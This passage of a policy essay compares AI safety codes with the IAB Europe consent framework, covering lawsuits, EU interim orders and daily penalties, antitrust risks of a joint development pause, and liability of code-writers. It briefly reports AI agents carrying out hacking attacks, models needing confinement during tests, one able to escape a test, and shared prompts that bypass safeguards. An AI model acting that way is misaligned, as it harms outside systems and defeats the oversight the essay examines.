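To sue under this law, private plaintiffs such as these groups must first show that they lost money or property because of the practice. In 2023 California's Supreme Court held that an organisation can meet this condition by diverting staff time to counter a practice that threatens its mission, which should help Public Citizen. If the groups win, they can get an injunction but not damages or civil penalties.

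A court seems unlikely to order a complete freeze. Executives' warnings may show that the companies knew of the risks, but they do not show that any law forbids building a very capable model. The claim about hacking looks stronger because breaking into computers is already illegal, and a judge could respond with a narrower order about how companies confine their models during tests.

A lawsuit can also have an effect before any ruling. Florida sued OpenAI in June over the safety of ChatGPT, and in September it asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. According to a Reuters report cited in Bot Mutiny, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models after that request and would not resume until it had added safeguards. The judge had not ruled by mid-November. The lawsuit may not have been the only reason for the pause, since news of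 the attacks by OpenAI's agents was also coming out in September.

### What is a ruling on a withdrawn model worth?

Suppose the Commission fines a developer for testing a model poorly, and the General Court upholds the decision 799 days later, after 13 newer models have come out. The developer would still owe the fine. Other companies would know more about what testing reflects "the state of the art" under the Act, and people harmed by the old model could cite the judgment in their own claims.

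The judgment could also affect the developer's current models, because companies tend to reuse their testing methods and security arrangements. If the court found a method inadequate, the developer would have trouble defending any newer model tested the same way. A decision about a fault in one model would be much less useful, as in the Belgian case, where the Market Court refused to rule on version 2.2 of the framework.

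Some harm would be beyond repair by the time the appeals ended. A judgment cannot undo a cyberattack, and if a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can recall the copies people have downloaded.

### Could regulators act sooner without repeating Belgium's mistakes?

The Commission's fastest remedy is an interim measure. Its procedural rules allow it to order one before formally opening a case, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest and an initial review of the evidence suggests an infringement. The measure may keep a model off the market.

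A developer would probably challenge the Commission's power to order interim measures. That power appears in rules the Commission adopted, but Articles 93 and 101 of the Act do not mention it, so the developer could argue that the Commission gave itself a power the legislators had not granted. Article 101 also does not list disobeying an interim order as a ground for a fine, although the Commission could still fine the developer for the underlying infringement.

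Daily penalties would put pressure on a company throughout an appeal. *Article 75c* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), added in July 2026, caps them at 5% of average daily turnover. A company with an annual turnover of €36.5 billion takes in €100 million a day, so it could owe up to €5 million per day of delay, a thousand times the Belgian penalty. At that rate, 799 days would come to almost €4 billion.

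But Article 75c covers only AI systems that the AI Office supervises, such as a chatbot that runs on its maker's own model. Article 101, which covers the models themselves, mentions periodic penalties in passing but doesn't expressly allow the Commission to impose them. Lawmakers could easily add that power. Mills reports that two US senators introduced a bill in September that would allow penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day.

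The Commission can use the Digital Services Act, which expressly provides for interim measures and daily penalties, but only where the AI is part of a large platform or search engine. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) notes that in January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act into the social network X over sexualised images made with its Grok chatbot.

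A regulator can also write an order that covers later versions of a model. The Commission's competition decisions often forbid a company from repeating the conduct or doing anything with an equivalent effect. In the earlier example of Alder, an order could require a new test whenever the company gives any of its models new tools. The order would have to be precise enough for Alder to know what it must do, or a court might annul it.

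The main objection to all these remedies is that haste causes errors, such as the Belgian authority's thin reasoning and its failure to hear IAB Europe. An interim order is riskier still, because it rests on incomplete evidence. If the Commission wrongly blocked a model, the developer could lose months of sales, and officials might hesitate to block a dangerous model later.

However, the steps the Belgian authority skipped would not have taken long. Under the final rules, a developer facing a fine has at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings, which is less than 3% of the time Zalando's case took. The draft described in PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* set the minimum at 14 days. The final rules set no similar minimum for interim orders, where the Belgian authority's mistake would be easiest to repeat.

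The Commission could reduce the risk by using interim orders mainly for narrow requirements that it can easily reverse, such as an independent check of a sandbox before the next hacking test. It should take more time before withdrawing a model, unless the danger is immediate. Having orders expire after a few weeks would also help, because the Commission would have to re-examine the evidence before renewing them.

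## Which features of the episode are particular to advertising?

The main feature particular to advertising is the conflict with the law. The TCF existed to keep a source of income lawful, and the GDPR restricted the data use that produced that income. Most AI safety codes have no comparable law to conflict with. AI also differs from advertising in the number of companies, the legal position of whoever writes the code, the kind of harm, and what the code demands of users. Several of these differences make an AI code harder to defeat in court but do little to protect the public.

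### A code with no law to break

IAB Europe had a strong reason to read "consent" and "legitimate interest" generously because its members' income depended on how those terms were read. AI developers mostly earn money by selling access to their models, which is generally legal without a safety code, so a code's writers have less reason to read legal terms generously. The nearest parallel in AI is copyright, because developers train models on books and articles whose owners often object.

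Safety still costs money. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, points out that the leading developers are private companies competing with one another, and that fierce competition may distort how they weigh the costs and benefits of being careful. IAB Europe's members wanted a code that permitted a lot, and AI developers likewise have a reason to want one that requires little.

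The law often lets AI companies decide how much risk to accept. Kaminski (2023), in *Regulating the Risks of AI*, found that American and European lawmakers were converging on risk regulation, which makes companies assess and reduce the dangers of a technology. This kind of regulation typically assumes that companies will use the technology, and it can make policy decisions look technical. In a passage quoted by the AI company Imbue, Kaminski calls the version applied to AI "light-touch law" that largely avoids licensing and "substantive standards". For example, California's SB 53 leaves the danger thresholds to the developer, and the EU's AI Act does not say how much risk may remain after mitigation.

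The absence of a legal limit on a code protects only the people who wrote it. If the EU had never passed the GDPR, the Belgian authority could not have fined IAB Europe for breaking it, but bid requests containing people's locations would still have gone to hundreds of companies. Users would have been no safer and would have lost a way to complain. Similarly, a court is less likely to strike down an AI safety code than it was to reject the TCF, so a weak code is more likely to stay in use.

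Lawmakers have some reason to leave limits open at first. Wolff, Lehr and Yoo (2024), in *Lessons from GDPR for AI Policymaking*, warn that hasty rules could raise costs without addressing the risks. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) suggested that voluntary schemes could help build the infrastructure for formal regulation, although it said self-regulation alone would probably be insufficient for the most advanced models. But these arguments justify only a temporary gap, because if lawmakers never set limits, the companies' own thresholds become permanent.

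### A few companies instead of hundreds

In June 2021 the TCF had 744 vendors and 74 consent management platforms, whereas the Frontier Model Forum has six members. Felstead cites a description of the race on AI safety as a collective action problem, in which all the companies would be better off cooperating but each believes it gains by not cooperating. Small groups usually solve such problems more easily.

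Suppose a scandal would cost an industry €600 million in lost business, split equally among its companies. With 744 vendors, each would lose about €800,000, so a vendor that could earn €2 million by ignoring refusals would profit even if it caused the scandal. If the industry were instead six AI developers, each would lose €100 million, far more than the €2 million it could gain.

This calculation is too favorable to AI developers in two ways. Releasing a powerful model before a rival may be worth far more than €2 million. The calculation also includes only the industry's losses, while an AI accident could mostly hurt people outside the industry.

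A small group also suffers more if one company stays out. The absence of any one small vendor made little difference to the TCF, and the vendor had more to lose by staying out. A leading AI developer, however, can refuse to sign a safety code and keep selling its models. Its rivals may then decide that being stricter would put them at too great a disadvantage.

For companies that do join, peer pressure should work better. Six chief executives can meet in one room, and each can follow what the other five release. The companies can also share information they would not publish. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* says all its members agreed to exchange information about threats, vulnerabilities and new capabilities of advanced AI. In a later *Progress Update*, the Forum reports that members have shared security flaws, sets of prompts that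 get around a model's safeguards, and improved safety procedures.

The same channel can serve commercial interests. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies were using the Forum to detect Chinese competitors that extract outputs from the companies' models to improve their own. Model copying can be a safety problem if the copy lacks safeguards, but stopping it also protects the companies' lead. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) had left open whether the Forum would lean towards collusion or cooperation, and the answer may depend on the project.

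### When competitors agree to slow down

Hundreds of advertising vendors would have struggled to run a secret cartel, but a handful of AI developers could do it more easily. A safety code also gives them a respectable reason to meet.

Felstead lists several ways developers could cooperate. They could test one another's models, report near misses, pool computing power for safety work, or agree to pause development when a model crosses a danger threshold. American courts judge most cooperation between competitors by its overall effect on competition, under the "rule of reason", but they automatically condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing. Joint testing seems fairly safe under these rules. A joint pause is riskier because it restricts what the companies produce.

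The issue reached court in September 2026. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had published an essay calling on the industry to slow down. Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*, reports that Amodei asked the American government to "mediate or at least enable" cooperation on safety. Amodei wrote that some of the conversations would need a narrow waiver from antitrust law, the American name for competition law. Sam Altman replied that OpenAI did not intend to wait for one. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

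Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business on 18 September, alleging that the companies agreed to improve their competing products more slowly (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). The plaintiffs have no leaked emails or confidential witnesses and rely almost entirely on the executives' public statements. They do not allege that the safety concerns are fake. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) adds that they do not object to the companies asking the government for regulation. The plaintiffs still have to prove that the companies agreed on a slower pace, and showing that they worked together on safety would not prove that.

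Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that some senators had already secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in that year's defence legislation before the talks moved on. Officials were less sympathetic. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, questioned the sincerity of companies that wanted both stricter safety rules and antitrust exemptions (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Law360 later reported the administration's view that the companies wanted to keep competitors out (*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse.

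The antitrust specialists whom the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) mostly preferred guidance to an exemption. One warned that industries have often set "anticompetitive standards under color of safety". Another doubted that agencies could legally weigh safety benefits against lost competition, citing a 1978 Supreme Court decision. In that case, a professional society of engineers had banned competitive bidding on the ground that low prices would lead to dangerous buildings, and the court rejected the argument.

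Better guidance may be coming. The FTC and Justice Department's 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors have not applied since 2024, and the agencies invited comments on new ones until 21 May (Justice Department, *DOJ and FTC Extend Deadline for Public Comment on Guidance*, 2026). Felstead suggests in Lawfare that the agencies could promise to judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. That would help companies like those the International Center for Law & Economics describes, which did not know what they could lawfully share about model copying, but it might not cover an agreed pause.

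The small number of developers therefore helps a modest code but creates legal risk for an ambitious one. No developer wants to pause alone, yet a joint pause is the measure most likely to bring an antitrust lawsuit. A law requiring all of them to pause would avoid this problem, because the companies would not have to agree among themselves.

### Who could sue the author of a bad code?

Neither the AI Act nor SB 53 has a rule like joint control that would make a body such as the Frontier Model Forum responsible for its advice.

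Competition law could apply to such a body, even if its code is about safety. In 1982 the US Supreme Court held the American Society of Mechanical Engineers liable after volunteers working on its boiler code had used their position to make a competitor's product look unsafe. But the Forum would be liable for excluding or restraining companies, not for asking too little of them, so a code with no demanding rules would carry the least legal risk. Competition law is therefore a poor substitute for the joint controller rule, under which IAB Europe was liable for failing to protect users.

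Negligence law is a closer match. In 1996 New Jersey's highest court upheld a verdict against the American Association of Blood Banks in favour of a patient who had caught HIV from a transfusion in 1984. The association had not recommended a test that could have screened out some infected blood. It had never dealt with the patient, but the court held that it owed patients a duty of care, partly because it had so much influence over blood banks.

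Courts in some other states have rejected claims against bodies that write standards, often because the body could not force anyone to follow them. The Forum would probably make the same argument, since it only gives advice. As with joint control, a body that can enforce its code is more likely to be liable for it.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes bodies with much more power. Governments would authorise several private organisations to certify AI developers. A certified developer would have a legal safe harbour, which the organisation could revoke if the developer broke its standards. Competition between these organisations is meant to keep the rules from becoming too complicated and expensive, but developers might also choose the most lenient certifier. Lawmakers who adopted this plan would need to decide whether an injured person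 could sue a certifier that had set its standards carelessly.

A body that cannot be held liable for its code has less to fear from publishing a weak one. But the lack of liability matters less for AI than it would have for advertising. The Belgian authority needed to hold IAB Europe responsible because nobody else could change the framework's design. An AI regulator with the necessary powers could order six developers to change their practices one by one.

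### Rare disasters and everyday harm

When the TCF failed to protect a person's refusal, that person usually suffered little measurable harm. Hardly anyone would hire a lawyer over one badly targeted advertisement, so organised campaigners had to bring the case. But these failures affected millions of people every day, which gave researchers many cases to study.

Nobody can measure the frequency of AI catastrophes that way. Suppose a bad safety code leaves a 2% chance of catastrophe each year and a good one leaves 0.2%. A company with the bad code has about a 90% chance of getting through five years without a catastrophe, compared with 99% for a company with the good one. If we initially thought a company's code was equally likely to be good or bad, five years without a catastrophe should make us think it only 52% likely to be good.

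Near misses provide better evidence, so an incident such as the attack on Hugging Face deserves a lot of attention. Felstead's proposal that developers tell one another about near misses would help, especially if regulators received the same reports.

AI developers have a stronger reason for caution than advertising vendors had, because AI could cause a disaster. An accident at one company could lead to strict rules for all of them, much as a second nuclear meltdown could have closed every American plant. A disaster would also affect executives and their families.

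However, a company cannot lose more than it owns. Imagine a developer worth $100 billion whose model has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the company's expected loss is at most $1 billion. If removing the risk costs $2 billion, the public would want the company to spend the money, but its shareholders might not.

Lawsuits are also less likely to correct a bad AI code in time. Kaminski explains in Lawfare's *The Developing Law of AI Regulation* that it is difficult to sue over AI harms because they tend to be systemic and hard to trace to a cause, and some have not happened yet. Risk regulation does not fill that gap, because it usually isn't designed to compensate injured people. Kaminski's longer article adds that it also lacks the feedback that liability gives, in which companies learn what to avoid from successful claims against others.

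In the Belgian case, late corrections could still have helped users, since most of them would be browsing the web the following year. An AI code might be corrected only after an irreversible disaster, which makes failure far more serious and a process as slow as the Belgian one harder to accept.

Some AI harms, however, can be studied on a large scale, as consent banners were. Kaminski also discusses software that screens job applicants, which can discriminate against many people at once, and researchers can test many such programs. An AI code that covers discrimination would therefore be easier to evaluate than one limited to catastrophes.

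### What the code asks of users

The TCF left the final decision to a person who wanted to read a web page. Most privacy laws have adopted this approach, which Solove and Hartzog (2024) call the "Individual Control Model" and argue against. The idea is deeply rooted. In Tech Policy Press' *What Kafka Can Teach Us About Privacy in the Age of AI*, Hartzog says that students asked to define privacy most often say it means control over personal information.

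Solove thinks AI makes the consent model's weaknesses more obvious. In his lecture slides *Artificial Intelligence and Privacy* (2026), he writes that most people "are not equipped to evaluate complex algorithms". IAPP's *A regulatory roadmap to AI and privacy*, which presents his argument, proposes expecting less of individuals and placing more duties on organisations.

AI safety codes already work without individual consent. People don't click a banner to accept the risk that a model will help someone attack a hospital, and refusing would not protect them from the attack. This gives the codes an advantage over the TCF, since they cannot fail because people clicked "accept" without reading or because the option to refuse was hidden on a second screen.

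But the banners also made the TCF visible to users and researchers, and users had a right to complain. Most people will never see an AI company's safety framework, and the EU's public complaints tool does not cover the main safety duties. Kaminski, in *The Developing Law of AI*, writes that risk regulation generally aims to reduce harm to society as a whole and often relies more on an expert agency than on the courts. If that agency is short of staff or under political pressure, the public has few ways to act in its place.

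### How far does the comparison with privacy law go?

Some scholars consider the EU's privacy and AI laws fundamentally different. In *The Pitfalls of the European Union’s Risk-Based Approach to Digital Rulemaking*, Leufer and Hidvegi (2024) argue that the shift from the GDPR's approach, which they see as based on rights, to the AI Act's risk-based approach weakens the protection of human rights. *The Illusory Normativity of Rights-Based AI Regulation* (2025) argues that EU AI law is an attempt to contain technological disruption through central risk management, and that it is popularly mistaken for a law based on individual rights because of the GDPR's influence.

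If they are right, the Belgian findings about consent have little direct application to AI safety codes. But Kaminski notes that the GDPR combines individual rights with risk regulation, and the Belgian decision covered both. IAB Europe had not assessed the framework's risks, secured the TC String against forgery or monitored participants closely enough. An AI developer that never asks anyone for consent could make similar mistakes.

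In *Artificial Intelligence and Privacy*, the article on which the slides are based, Solove argues that reformed privacy law would go a long way towards solving AI's privacy problems, though some commentators doubt that privacy law is suited to AI. His argument is plausible for the use of personal data in training, profiling and surveillance, but such reform would not help much with a model that can design a weapon or escape from a test.

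Wolff and colleagues take a position between the two. They compared the GDPR with the draft AI Act on which organisations each law covers, how far it lets them assess themselves, what penalties it sets and how much technical knowledge its enforcement needs. Based on experience with the GDPR, they expected self-assessment and technical complexity to cause serious enforcement problems under the AI Act. But they also considered the problems AI regulation must address "much more complex, broader, and more uncertain" than those the GDPR addresses.

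European lawmakers quickly changed their minds about how to regulate systems like ChatGPT. In early 2023 Dragoș Tudorache, one of the European Parliament's two lead negotiators on the AI Act, said he did not expect the Act to cover generative AI in depth. By that December, the negotiators had agreed on special duties for the most powerful general-purpose models. Advertising technology changed too, but IAB Europe's central question, whether a company may use someone's data, stayed the same from one version of the framework to the next. The people writing an AI safety code may have to add dangers that nobody had listed when they began.
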